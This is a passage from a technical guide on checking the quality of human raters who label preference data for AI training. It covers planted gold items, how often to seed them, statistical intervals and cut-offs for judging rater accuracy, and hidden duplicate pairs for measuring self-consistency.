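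Even without this experiment, there is a reason to match formats: gold accuracy predicts the quality of live work only if the rater takes the same care over both, and anyone who reads an instructed check can tell it is a check. Passing one is also weak evidence of careful work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which had people label German TikTok comments about immigration, the researchers excluded one candidate who passed the instructed checks but agreed too little with the others about which comments were negative (an average kappa of 0.13).

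Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of answer keys in *How Humans Help LLMs*, although all four also worked on the Prolific study. They argue that checking raters against experts works poorly for preference data because raters can legitimately differ, and they propose monitoring self-consistency instead. The two positions are compatible if a project uses gold items for near-certain pairs and hidden duplicates for the rest.

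### Spreading the items through the queue

A rater who handles several kinds of task needs gold items for each. Suppose 60% of the live queue is general conversation, 30% is code and 10% is mathematics. If 100 gold items follow the same proportions, only ten test mathematics. The project can plant more mathematics items, but it has to weight the results by each task's share of the live work. A rater who gets 95% right on conversation, 80% on code and 60% on mathematics has a weighted accuracy of 87%. If each task had the same number of gold items, the unweighted accuracy would be 78%.

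Across the gold items, the accepted response should be on the left about half the time and shouldn't usually be the longer one. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues) studied how the mix of answers in training questions affected people judging search results. An even mix worked best, according to the summary in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*.

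If every twentieth item is gold, an observant rater can find the gold items by counting. A better method is to give each place in the queue a 5% chance of holding a gold item. Over 200 pairs, this produces ten gold items on average and usually between four and 16. A project that needs exactly ten can put one at a random place in each block of 20, but a rater who learns this rule and spots the gold item in third place in a block knows that the next 17 items are live.

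Each rater should see the items in a different order, so that colleagues can't warn each other about what is coming. *LLMAdBench* shuffled the order for each participant and didn't let the same advertised product or company appear in consecutive questions. A similar rule can stop two gold items on the same subject from appearing consecutively. Gold items should also appear throughout the working day, since testing only in the morning won't show how raters perform when they are tired.

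### Choosing a seeding rate

There is no standard seeding rate. Bragg, Mausam and Weld write in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that people who commission crowd work typically make a fixed 10 to 30% of every worker's questions gold, which they call arbitrary and wasteful. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used about ten instructed checks per 100 items in its qualification test, five in its pilot and three in its main round, with at least two per person in each phase.

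At a 5% seeding rate, a rater who judges 200 pairs a day answers ten gold items a day, and so needs ten working days to answer 100.

| Seeding rate | Gold items a day | Live pairs a day | Working days to reach 100 gold answers | Live labels submitted by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 196 | 25 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 2.5 | 400 |

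For a team of 50 raters, a 5% gold rate uses 500 judgments a day, the full-time work of two and a half people. The delay in detecting careless raters may be a bigger problem than the wages. A rater who guesses from the first morning will have added 1,900 labels to the dataset by the hundredth gold answer, though a project should be able to detect someone that careless much sooner.

Higher rates also use up gold items faster. At ten a day, a rater who stays for 60 working days needs 600 different items to avoid seeing a repeat.

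*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 2,000 labels, that is about 45, or a little over 2%. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating prices and wasn't designed for comparing AI responses. It also doesn't account for how confident the project needs to be about each worker.

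### Testing before and during the work

A qualifying test gives candidates gold items before they get any live work. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises that the test cover the different kinds of question in the job and be hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions. A good test screens out people who can't do the work. But candidates know they are being tested, so it measures what they can do when they try.

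Pass marks are also crude on short tests. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* required 80% on its instructed checks, so it excluded someone who missed one of three.

A training phase lets raters practise on realistic work before the project relies on their labels. Zhang and colleagues divided their raters into queues of 500 people from one country and language. A queue could start the main work only when its members had together passed at least 85% of their attention tests. Such a rule can reveal a problem that affects a whole group, such as a badly translated guideline. But a queue could pass even if 75 of its members failed every test, so the researchers also checked people individually and removed more than 350 over the whole project. In the main phase, they asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices and audited these.

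Neither method detects a rater who starts well and then loses interest. Continuous seeding can, which is the main reason to use it. A sensible arrangement combines a short qualifying test for basic ability, a training phase with explanations, and a low rate of hidden gold items for as long as the rater stays.

### Silent gold and visible gold

Silent gold records the result without showing it to the rater, while visible gold shows the rater the accepted answer right after submission. Visible gold can correct a misunderstanding within minutes and lets raters object to a wrong answer key, but it also reveals which item was a test.

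The most detailed evidence comes from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a study by researchers at Amazon and two universities. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around faces in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces, rather than making preference judgments. The researchers scored how closely the boxes overlapped with the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect score and zero for any missed face.

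Workers averaged 73.7 without gold. Paying by the number of faces, offering a bonus for extra faces, splitting up the photographs and having workers build on each other's boxes all failed to improve on this. Visible gold helped a little, whichever schedule the researchers used:

| Schedule for visible gold | Average score |
|---|---|
| A fixed number at the start | 75.5 |
| One item in five throughout | 75.5 |
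| Frequent at first (items 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 50), then one in 20 | 75.7 |

These averages are almost identical, but accuracy fell as workers completed more photographs in the group without gold and in the group that had it only at the start. It held steady in the other two groups. The front-loaded schedule used only 11 gold items in the first 100, compared with 20 for the regular one. Workers did about equally well whether the researchers warned them that poor results would bar them from future tasks or offered a bonus for good ones.

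A final version reached 79.3. It combined the front-loaded schedule with bonus tiers, a running accuracy score on the screen and a rule that blocked people after repeated failures. Because it combined these changes, the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of removing poor workers. It also had no group with silent gold, so it doesn't show that feedback works better than silent monitoring. The significance tests compared individual submissions, although a few people may have produced many of them, and only 24 workers supplied the whole baseline.

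Applying the result to preference work takes some care, because feedback on which of two birthday messages is better would show the rater somebody else's taste, whereas feedback on a missed face points out a fact. A rater who wants to keep the job will learn to imitate that taste, so gold accuracy would rise while the labels became less representative of what people prefer. Visible gold is best for pairs that a fact or a written guideline settles. It suits training, while silent gold is better for measuring ordinary work afterward. The two need separate sets of items, because an item whose answer a rater has already seen no longer tests their judgment.

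### Seeding new and doubtful raters more heavily

With a flat gold rate, a project tests someone with 500 good gold answers as often as someone who started yesterday. Suppose a project instead makes 20% of a new rater's items gold for two days and then drops to 5%. The rater reaches 100 gold answers on the fourth day, after submitting 700 live labels. At a constant 5%, reaching 100 would have taken ten days, and the project would have accepted 1,900 live labels by then.

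The same temporary increase makes sense when an experienced rater moves to a new language or type of task, or when the guidelines change substantially, because earlier results may no longer apply. It also makes sense when a rater's recent work raises doubts, such as when they miss a few gold items or suddenly spend half as long on each pair.

The trigger can be sensitive because extra testing does the rater little harm. If a project raises the rate of gold items whenever someone misses at least two of ten, it will do so for about 85% of raters whose true accuracy is 70% and 26% of raters whose true accuracy is 90%. The second figure is acceptable for a few days of extra checks but far too high for dismissing people.

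In the final version of the face-labelling study, a worker who failed a gold item immediately got another, until they passed one or had failed three in a row with an average below the minimum. An immediate follow-up does no harm when gold items are visible, but it could help workers identify honeypots. With honeypots, it is safer to raise the worker's chance of getting one over the next day or two.

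Uneven seeding distorts any average that pools all the gold answers. Suppose 90 raters are 90% accurate and see ten gold items a day, while ten raters are 70% accurate and see 40. The pooled gold accuracy is about 84%, but the live labels are about 88% accurate on average. The project should calculate each rater's accuracy separately, then average the results, weighting each by the number of live labels that rater supplied.

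### What the tools do

Kili Technology lets staff turn on honeypot scoring at one step of a project's workflow, such as the initial labelling or a later review. Staff upload reference labels for selected items in the project. They can exclude parts of the form from the score, which would be useful if raters also have to write a reason for each comparison. The seeding rate depends on which items staff choose and who receives them.

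Potato, an annotation tool, offers more control over timing. The sample settings in Potato's *Quality Control Features* insert an instructed attention check after every ten items and a gold item after every 20. Answering an attention check in under three seconds counts as a failure. Raters get a warning after two failures and are blocked after five. Gold items are silent by default, and the sample settings flag anyone who scores below 70% after ten of them. Projects can insert attention checks at random instead of at a fixed interval, but the sample settings for gold items show only a fixed interval.

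Potato can also turn an item into gold automatically once at least three people have answered it and all agree. Three matching votes are too few for preferences. Automatic promotion also means that raters who arrive at different times are checked against different gold items, so Potato reports accuracy on staff-supplied gold separately.

When set to "training" mode, Potato loads the gold file but never shows raters any gold items. The software now warns about this, but any project would still be wise to do a trial run with a dummy account that deliberately gives wrong answers and check that the failures appear in the results.

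Qure.ai's system hides three gold calls in each batch of 30. Annotators can do at most two batches a day, so they see up to six gold calls a day and need about 17 working days to reach 100. When a gold call enters a batch, the system freezes a copy of the accepted answer so that a later correction can't silently change an old score. If the software that scores translations is unavailable, the system marks the annotator's result "ungradable" instead of counting it as zero. Khan admits that the pass marks of 85% for transcription and 90% for the other tasks are educated guesses.

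The fixed number of gold calls is a weakness, because an annotator who knows it can relax for the rest of the batch after recognising three. Varying the number from one to five would keep the same average and avoid that problem. Comparison raters may need a different rate of gold items, because transcribing a four-minute call takes far longer than judging most pairs.

### Keeping planted answers out of the training data

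A project should mark every planted item in its database when it creates the item, in a field raters can't see. It can then remove all answers to planted items, including correct ones, before training. If 50 raters answer the same gold item and their answers stay in the training data, that pair counts 50 times as heavily as a live pair with one label.

Instructed checks do the most obvious damage when they are used to train a reward model. A model trained on the bakery example could learn that a response is better when it includes an instruction to choose it. Deliberately damaged responses might teach the model to detect scrambled words or other faults that the assistant rarely produces.

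Natural pairs taken from the live queue are less of a problem. The project can return each one to the training data once, with its accepted answer, so that the expert work isn't wasted. It should be more careful about testing a reward model on them, because a model that helped choose pairs it was certain about will score much higher on them than on ordinary pairs.

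## Estimating a rater's accuracy from gold answers

A rater who gives the accepted answer on 18 of 20 gold items has a gold accuracy of 90%. The goal is to estimate the rater's true accuracy, the share they would get right over an endless supply of similar items. With only 20 items, the two can differ considerably by chance. A rater with a true accuracy of 80% will get 18 or more right about one time in five, and a rater with a true accuracy of 95% will get 18 or fewer right about one time in four.

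These figures come from the binomial distribution. It gives the chance of k right answers out of n when each has the same probability a of being right and no answer affects another:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k)

The formula describes agreement with the answer key, so errors in the gold carry over into every result below.

### From a count to an interval

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval. A sound method produces ranges that contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. The textbook method takes the measured accuracy m and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n). For 18 right answers out of 20, this gives 77% to 103%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, even though 20 right answers don't prove that the rater is perfect.

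The textbook method also has a less visible flaw. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often its intervals contain the true value. Applied to 100 gold items, their figures are 95.2% for a rater with a true error rate of 10.6% and 91.1% for one with a rate of 10.7%. They recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

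The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy under which the observed score would be unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Gold answers right | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

All five raters have the same gold accuracy, but only the last two have enough gold answers to show clearly that their true accuracy is above 80%. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues suggest a shortcut of adding two right answers and two wrong ones, then using the textbook formula for the interval. For 180 right answers out of 200, this also gives 85% to 93%.

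*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports similar results for tests of language models, where the arithmetic is the same. In simulations with 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, and so did a simple Bayesian method that treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the Bayesian method also gives 70% to 97%.

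Both methods assume that a rater's answers are independent, but answers to gold items can easily be correlated. A project might make 20 items by damaging each of five responses, all on different topics, in four ways. A rater who knows nothing about one topic may then miss all four of its items. If the correlation between answers on the same topic is 0.3, the 20 items carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few questions, the textbook interval is unreliable even after the standard adjustment for such clusters. The easiest precaution is to give each rater only one version of each response.

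A single accuracy figure can also hide a simple fault. Crowdsourcing researchers often use a "two-coin" model, which gives each worker one accuracy for items whose true label is 0 and another for items whose true label is 1. For comparisons, the equivalent is to score gold items separately by which side the accepted response was on. On a balanced set of 20, a rater who always clicks left will get ten right, the same as a typical rater who guesses at random, but the separate scores will be ten out of ten for the left and zero out of ten for the right.

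### The errors of a cut-off

A common rule is to remove anyone who scores below a fixed mark. Under a binomial model, a mark of 16 out of 20 fails about 4% of raters with a true accuracy of 90% and passes about 24% of those with a true accuracy of 70%. It would therefore wrongly remove about 22 of every 500 raters with 90% accuracy. Moving the mark reduces one type of error but increases the other.

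| Minimum score out of 20 | Raters at 90% who fail | Raters at 70% who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32% | 4% |
| 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 16 | 4% | 24% |
| 15 | 1% | 42% |
| 14 | 0.2% | 61% |

*Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) analyses the same kind of rule for hiring, where an employer gives every candidate the same number of imperfect tests and accepts those who pass enough of them. The paper assumes that candidates are either skilled or unskilled, but real raters also fall in between. A rater whose true accuracy is exactly 80% will score below the pass mark of 16 about 37% of the time.

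The share of removed raters who are good depends on how common weak raters are. If the 500 good raters work alongside 50 whose true accuracy is 70%, the rule removes about 22 good raters and 38 weak ones, so more than a third of those removed are good. The share is higher among raters who miss the pass mark by one item. About 16 good raters and nine weak ones will score exactly 15, so nearly two-thirds of the raters removed with that score are good.

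Removing good raters by mistake also wastes labels. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) notes that platforms typically discard everything a removed worker submitted, so other workers have to redo it. At a 2% seeding rate, a rater who judges 200 pairs a day answers 20 gold items in a five-day week and submits 980 live labels. Removing 22 good raters at the end of the week would throw away more than 21,000 labels from people who were right about 90% of the time. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) adds that an employer who fires many good workers gets a bad reputation and finds it harder to attract new ones. It therefore calls for a confidence interval for each worker's error rate before acting on it.

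A project can follow that advice by removing raters only when their whole Wilson interval lies below 80%. With 20 gold items, this means a score of 12 or less. Only about one in 2,400 good raters scores that low, but the rule also removes only 23% of raters with a true accuracy of 70%. After 100 items, it removes 70% of them.

### Pooling several weeks

The obvious remedy is to wait for more answers. Keeping the pass mark at 80% and adding up the weeks reduces both errors at once:

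| Gold answers counted | Pass mark | Raters at 90% who fail | Raters at 70% who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (20) | 16 | 4.3% | 24% |
| Two weeks (40) | 32 | 1.5% | 11% |
| Five weeks (100) | 80 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Pooling is different from applying the one-week rule every week. A good rater has a 4.3% chance of failing each week, so the chance of failing at least once in 12 weeks is 41%. A project that removes people after one bad week will eventually lose most of its good raters.

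The drawback of pooling is that it assumes the rater's accuracy hasn't changed. Someone who works at 95% accuracy for four weeks and then clicks at random for a fifth will score about 86 out of 100 and pass comfortably, although the last week's score of about ten out of 20 would have revealed the change. A sensible compromise is to use the pooled score for decisions about the rater's job and the latest week's score to decide whether to look more closely.

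A rolling window drops old answers as new ones arrive. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of long-term work on Mechanical Turk, judged workers on their last 30 attention checks. Workers could get only one wrong under a 96% threshold and eight wrong under a 70% threshold. By the binomial formula, a worker whose true accuracy is exactly 96% would fail the stricter threshold in a given window about a third of the time, while a worker whose true accuracy is 70% would pass the looser one about 43% of the time.

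### Shrinking towards the group average

If most raters on a project are about 90% accurate, a newcomer who scores 14 out of 20 is probably better than 70%. A project can build this into the estimate by adding some imaginary answers at the group's average accuracy. If the group average is g, the weight is w imaginary answers and the rater has k right out of n, the estimate is:

(k + wg) / (n + w)

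The weight w depends on how much raters' true accuracies vary. If their standard deviation is s, a standard choice is w = g(1 − g)/s² − 1. With an average accuracy g of 90% and an s of five percentage points, w is 35, and the newcomer's estimate is 83%. A rater with 140 right out of 200 also has a raw score of 70%, but their estimate is 73% because they have many more gold answers to set against the 35 imaginary ones.

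The correction matters most when a project ranks raters who have answered different numbers of gold items. A newcomer with 10 out of 10 correct has a higher raw score than a veteran with 190 out of 200, but after shrinking, the veteran's estimate is 94% and the newcomer's is 92%. Without the correction, the raters at the top and bottom of the ranking will mostly be people with very few gold answers.

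The spread in raw scores overstates s because it includes luck. With 20 items each, raters who were all 90% accurate would still have scores with a standard deviation of almost seven points. A project that observes a spread of about eight points should therefore set s to about five points. The choice of s has a large effect. Workers in a preliminary test for *A Glimpse Far into the Future* averaged 94% with a standard deviation of ten points, and using that raw spread as s gives a weight of fewer than five imaginary answers.

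Shrinking works badly if the workforce contains a small, distinct group of people who aren't trying. A rater who guesses at random and gets ten out of 20 right receives an estimate of 75% under the weights above, because the formula treats them as an unlucky member of the main group. Shrinking everyone towards the same average can also be unfair, so raters in a language with harder material should have their own average.

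Some methods estimate accuracy without gold answers. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) derives confidence intervals for workers' error rates from how often they disagree with each other, using three or more workers who all do the same tasks. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* describes models that estimate workers' accuracy from the current distribution of answers, and notes that the choice of method matters significantly when each worker has given few votes. These methods are useful when gold is scarce, but on preference data they can count an unusual taste as an error.

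### Testing after every answer

A sequential test avoids wasting gold items on raters whose quality is already clear, as a fixed-length test does, because it updates the evidence after every answer and stops once there is enough. To tell a rater with 90% accuracy from one with 70%, the project starts with a ratio of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the ratio by the probability that the weaker rater would give that answer, divided by the probability that the stronger rater would. A right answer therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3.

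The stopping points depend on the error rates the project will accept. If it wants to fail at most about 1% of good raters and pass at most about 5% of weak ones, it fails a rater when the ratio reaches 95 (0.95/0.01) and passes them when the ratio falls to about 0.05 (0.05/0.99). Twelve right answers in a row are enough to pass, and five wrong ones in a row are enough to fail. When a rater gives a mix of right and wrong answers, it takes more than four right answers to offset each wrong one.

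A fixed test needs 57 items for the same error rates. The sequential test averages between 25 and 30 items for raters who are clearly good or clearly weak. Borderline raters need more, with an average above 50 for a rater whose true accuracy is about 81%. At four gold items a day, the sequential test typically finishes seven or eight working days sooner.

A rater who passes can become careless later, so the project has to restart the test after each pass. Someone who answers ten gold items a day for 60 working days will go through the test about 23 times. If each test has a 1% risk of failing a good rater, about a fifth of good raters would fail at some point. For long-term monitoring, the project should set a much lower limit on this risk or treat a failure as a reason for extra gold items.

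*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) adapts sequential tests to the items themselves, using them to decide which worker to ask next about an item and when to stop asking. This saves labels when several people judge each pair, but it doesn't test whether any one rater is careful.

Small differences between raters take many gold items to detect under any of these schemes. With a fixed test and the same two error rates, distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80% takes roughly 185 gold items, and distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 660. At ten a day, the second comparison would take more than three months of working days. A project that pays a bonus for 90% and nothing for 85% is therefore rewarding luck to a considerable extent, unless it has hundreds of gold answers per rater.

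### From accuracy to commitment

Gold accuracy doesn't directly measure how often a rater pays attention, because a rater who guesses at random is still right half the time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model attention with the commitment level η, the share of pairs the rater judges with care. Their model also covers cases where the expert who checks the work might reasonably have answered differently.

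With coin flips on the rest, the rater chooses the first response in a given pair with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). The expert chooses it with probability p_e. Rater and expert agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second. If they decide independently, the probability of agreement is:

[1/2 + η(p − 1/2)] × p_e + [1/2 − η(p − 1/2)] × (1 − p_e) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

Liu and colleagues define c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), which is separate from the certainty score used to select gold. The probability of agreement is then (1 + cη)/2. Averaged over all the pairs the expert checks, it becomes:

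(1 + c̄η)/2

The quantity c̄ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to prefer the same response. If they would always choose the same one, c̄ is 1 and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert every time. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, c̄ is 0 and every rater agrees with the expert half the time, however careful they are. If raters and the expert tend to prefer opposite responses, c̄ is negative and more careful raters agree with the expert less often.

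An ordinary gold item is a special case in which the "expert" always gives the same answer. If that answer is the one most people prefer, c is 2p − 1. For near-certain gold with p = 0.99 it is 0.98, and a project can turn gold accuracy a into an estimate of commitment:

η = (2a − 1)/c̄

A gold accuracy of 90% means a commitment level of about 82%, so the rater is guessing on nearly one item in five. At a gold accuracy of 70%, the rater is guessing on about six in ten. The conversion doubles the uncertainty. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the accuracy interval of 70% to 97% becomes a commitment interval of about 41% to 96%. For 180 out of 200, the commitment interval is 72% to 89%.

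For example, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues suggest a target commitment of 95% and a penalty below 80%. On near-certain gold, those levels mean accuracies of about 97% and 89%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error takes about 130 gold items, somewhat more than the paper's suggested maximum of 100.

### Why close pairs make checking expensive

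Many projects check raters by having an expert judge a random sample of their finished work instead of planting gold items. The sample has about the same proportion of close pairs as the live queue. The table below compares a fully careful rater with one who flips a coin on 20% of pairs, assuming that p is the same for every pair in a queue and that the expert has the same p.

| Preference probability | Careful rater's agreement with expert | Agreement at 80% commitment | Fewest pairs any method could need | Pairs needed when counting agreements |
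|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 65 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 76% | 55 | 440 |
| 0.80 | 68% | 64% | 150 | 1,900 |
| 0.70 | 58% | 56% | 430 | 10,000 |
| 0.60 | 52% | 52% | 1,900 | 170,000 |

The last column allows a 5% chance of each error. The column before it comes from a bound that Liu and colleagues prove. For any method of testing n pairs, the chance of passing a careless rater plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least:

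½ × e^(−nD)

D measures how different the two raters' labels look on an average pair. On close pairs a careful rater's choices look almost random, so D is tiny and n has to be large. The table gives the smallest n at which the bound allows the two errors to add up to 10%. These figures are optimistic because the bound assumes the tester knows the exact p for every pair, and even with that knowledge there may be no test that achieves them.

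Counting agreements does much worse than the bound because the expert's votes are also partly random. Using a panel to first establish which response most people prefer removes that noise. When p = 0.80, comparing the rater with the majority choice instead of one expert's vote reduces the number of pairs needed from about 1,900 to about 530.

Liu and colleagues applied their bound to four preference datasets. Bringing the combined error down to a reasonable level takes roughly 100 to 500 inspected pairs per rater for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Skywork's dataset needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks them weekly, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred pairs per rater each time. The researchers point out that a company with enough experts for this could have them label the data instead,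 though it would then need a way to check the experts.

The range of 100 to 500 depends on estimates of p that nobody can verify directly. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, the estimates came from reward models and were adjusted to match the datasets' labels. HelpSteer's came from human scores on five qualities, and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4's scores. When p comes from a reward model, a pair can look close because people are divided or because the model is bad at judging it. If reward models are often unsure about pairs that people find easy, experts would need to inspect fewer pairs than the bound suggests.

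Near-certain gold avoids most of this expense by leaving out the close pairs. But it measures effort only on easy pairs, so the project has to assume that the rater works just as hard on difficult ones.

### When the expert and the rater differ

The model's most important assumption is that the rater and the expert share preferences, or that the project knows how closely their preferences match. Agreement depends on c̄ and η only through their product, so a careless rater with ordinary tastes can get the same score as a careful rater with unusual tastes.

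If an expert's p_e is 0.9 for the response they favour on every pair, a careful rater with the same preferences has a c̄ of 0.64 and will agree with the expert 82% of the time. Suppose a second careful rater has the opposite preference on a quarter of the pairs, perhaps because they like shorter answers. Their c̄ is 0.32 and they will agree with the expert 66% of the time. A project that assumes a c̄ of 0.64 for everyone will conclude that the second rater is guessing on half the pairs. A careful rater who differed from the expert on half the pairs would have the same agreement rate as someone who guesses on all of them.

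A project can estimate c̄ by asking several people it knows to be careful to judge the inspected pairs. If they agree with the expert 73% of the time, c̄ is about 0.46. This is better than guessing c̄, but it can lead to impossible values. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Using the researchers' c̄ gives the raters a commitment level of 117%. Sampling error may explain some of this, but the raters could also have had steadier preferences than the researchers.

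The model also assumes that each rater has a single commitment level for all pairs, whereas real raters may read short responses carefully and skim long ones. It treats inattention as coin-flipping, so it can't represent someone who always picks the longer response. It covers only two-way choices, without ties or degrees of preference.

### The square-root rule

The square-root rule of thumb for the number of gold items comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013), which studied people estimating numerical quantities such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ questions, k of which are control questions with known answers. Increasing k gives more information about the worker's errors but leaves fewer estimates of the unknown quantities.

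In the simplest version, each worker consistently guesses too high or too low by some amount, with random noise on top. The project measures this bias on the control questions and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. The average squared error of the final estimates is then proportional to:

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

If workers differ in bias, the error is smallest when k is about √ℓ, or about 32 for a worker who answers 1,000 questions. If they differ in how noisy they are instead, the best k is about √(2ℓ), or 45. If they differ in both, it is about √(3ℓ), or 55.

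These figures apply when the project scores workers on the control questions alone. It can also use every answer to estimate workers' errors and the unknown quantities together. The best number of controls is then about ℓ, the number of questions each worker answers, divided by the square root of the number of unknown quantities. With 10,000 unknown quantities, a worker who answers 1,000 questions needs only about ten controls. But this joint method can do badly when its assumptions about workers are wrong. When the researchers simulated biased workers and analysed the data as if they had no bias, almost half of all questions had to be controls, and the method still did worse than scoring on controls alone.

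They also tested the theory on 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items and 386 people's predictions of the point differences in 245 American football games. The square-root rule matched the football data well. For the prices, the best number of controls tended to be higher than predicted, although using the predicted number didn't increase the error much.

The rule doesn't carry over to comparison pairs. An estimate of a price shows how far off the worker was and in which direction, while a gold comparison shows only whether the rater was right. The theory is also about minimising the error in an average of several people's estimates, where one unreliable worker does limited harm. A preference project that collects one label per pair has no such average, and it may also need to decide whether to keep an individual rater. With the rule's 32 gold items for 1,000 answers,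 the interval for the accuracy of a rater who got 29 right would be 76% to 97%. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* also warns that a small number of gold questions in a large batch isn't worthwhile.

For comparisons, it makes more sense to choose the number of gold items based on the decision they need to support. A project that only needs to catch raters with 70% accuracy can aim for about 60 near-certain gold items per rater, or use a sequential test, which usually needs half as many. One that wants to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80% should plan for nearly 200. If a rater judges 200 pairs a day and 5% of them are gold items, the first target takes about six working days and the second about 19.

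## Designing hidden duplicates and interpreting the agreement rate

Hidden duplicates need no answer key, so they cost much less than gold items. They give a rater's self-consistency rate, or agreement rate.

Few researchers measure how often annotators agree with their own earlier answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the paper measured it either, though one described it as "low-hanging fruit" for assessing an annotator.

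### Which pairs to repeat

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose repeating a random subset of each rater's pairs. Because the pairs are chosen at random, the agreement rate reflects the live queue, including its share of close calls. The rater's first answer is an ordinary label that can stay in the training data, so each duplicate requires only one extra judgment. The project should leave out the second answer so that the pair doesn't count twice.

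A project shouldn't choose duplicates based on the rater's first answers. Repeating the pairs on which a rater disagreed with colleagues makes careful people look erratic. If a rater has a 90% chance of preferring one response each time they judge a pair, they will agree with themselves 82% of the time on randomly chosen pairs of this kind, but only 10% of the time on pairs where they first gave their less usual answer.

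Raters' agreement rates are comparable only if their duplicates are similarly difficult. Suppose two careful raters choose between two responses, and one has a 90% chance of picking their usual answer each time they see a duplicate, while the other, whose duplicates are harder, has an 80% chance. If their repeat judgments are independent, the first will agree with themselves 82% of the time and the second 68%, a difference of 14 points. Drawing everyone's duplicates from the same mix of tasks removes most of this problem.

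### How long to wait

A rater who remembers choosing the rhyming birthday message on Tuesday may choose it again on Thursday just to be consistent. If a rater remembers and repeats the first answer on a share m of duplicates, and would otherwise agree with themselves at a rate r, the measured rate is:

m + (1 − m)r

With r at 68%, remembering a quarter of the duplicates raises the measured rate to 76%, and remembering half raises it to 84%.

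Perception researchers have long repeated items to measure how noisy people's judgments are, a technique called the double-pass method. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, participants completed blocks of 100 trials in which the last 50 repeated the first 50 in shuffled order. This short gap can work for visual patterns that are hard to remember individually, but it is too short for most AI responses. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) studied surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates. In one of their studies, 474 people made 15 choices and were given the same choices again a week later in random order.

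The drawback of waiting longer is that the rater may change in the meantime. One interviewee in *Data Annotation as Measurement* pointed out that people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work. A rater who learns to check sources will reverse some earlier choices, and those reversals are improvements. If the guidelines change between the two showings, the project should leave the duplicate out of the score.

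A gap of about a week, with several hundred other pairs in between, is a reasonable starting point. The project can test it by repeating different pairs after one day, three days, one week and two weeks. If memory is inflating agreement, the rate should fall as the gap grows and then level off, and the shortest gap at which it has leveled off is the one to use. A rate that keeps falling suggests that raters' standards are drifting. If 50 raters each answer ten duplicates at every gap, each pooled rate will have a margin of error of at least four percentage points.

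Repeating items also takes time, and tired people make more mistakes. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in measuring reliability, that retesting can increase carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax standards. The paper instead proposes checking whether a rater's comparisons are consistent with each other, which doesn't require showing any pair twice. For example, a rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But only two of the eight possible sets of answers to three such comparisons are contradictory, so a rater answering at random would pass 75% of the time. The check also requires three responses to the same prompt.

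### Swapping sides

A rater who always clicks the left-hand response scores 100% on unswapped duplicates, the same as a careful rater with settled tastes. Swapping the two responses makes the habit easy to spot, because the rater who always clicks left then scores 0%, far below the 50% expected from random clicking.

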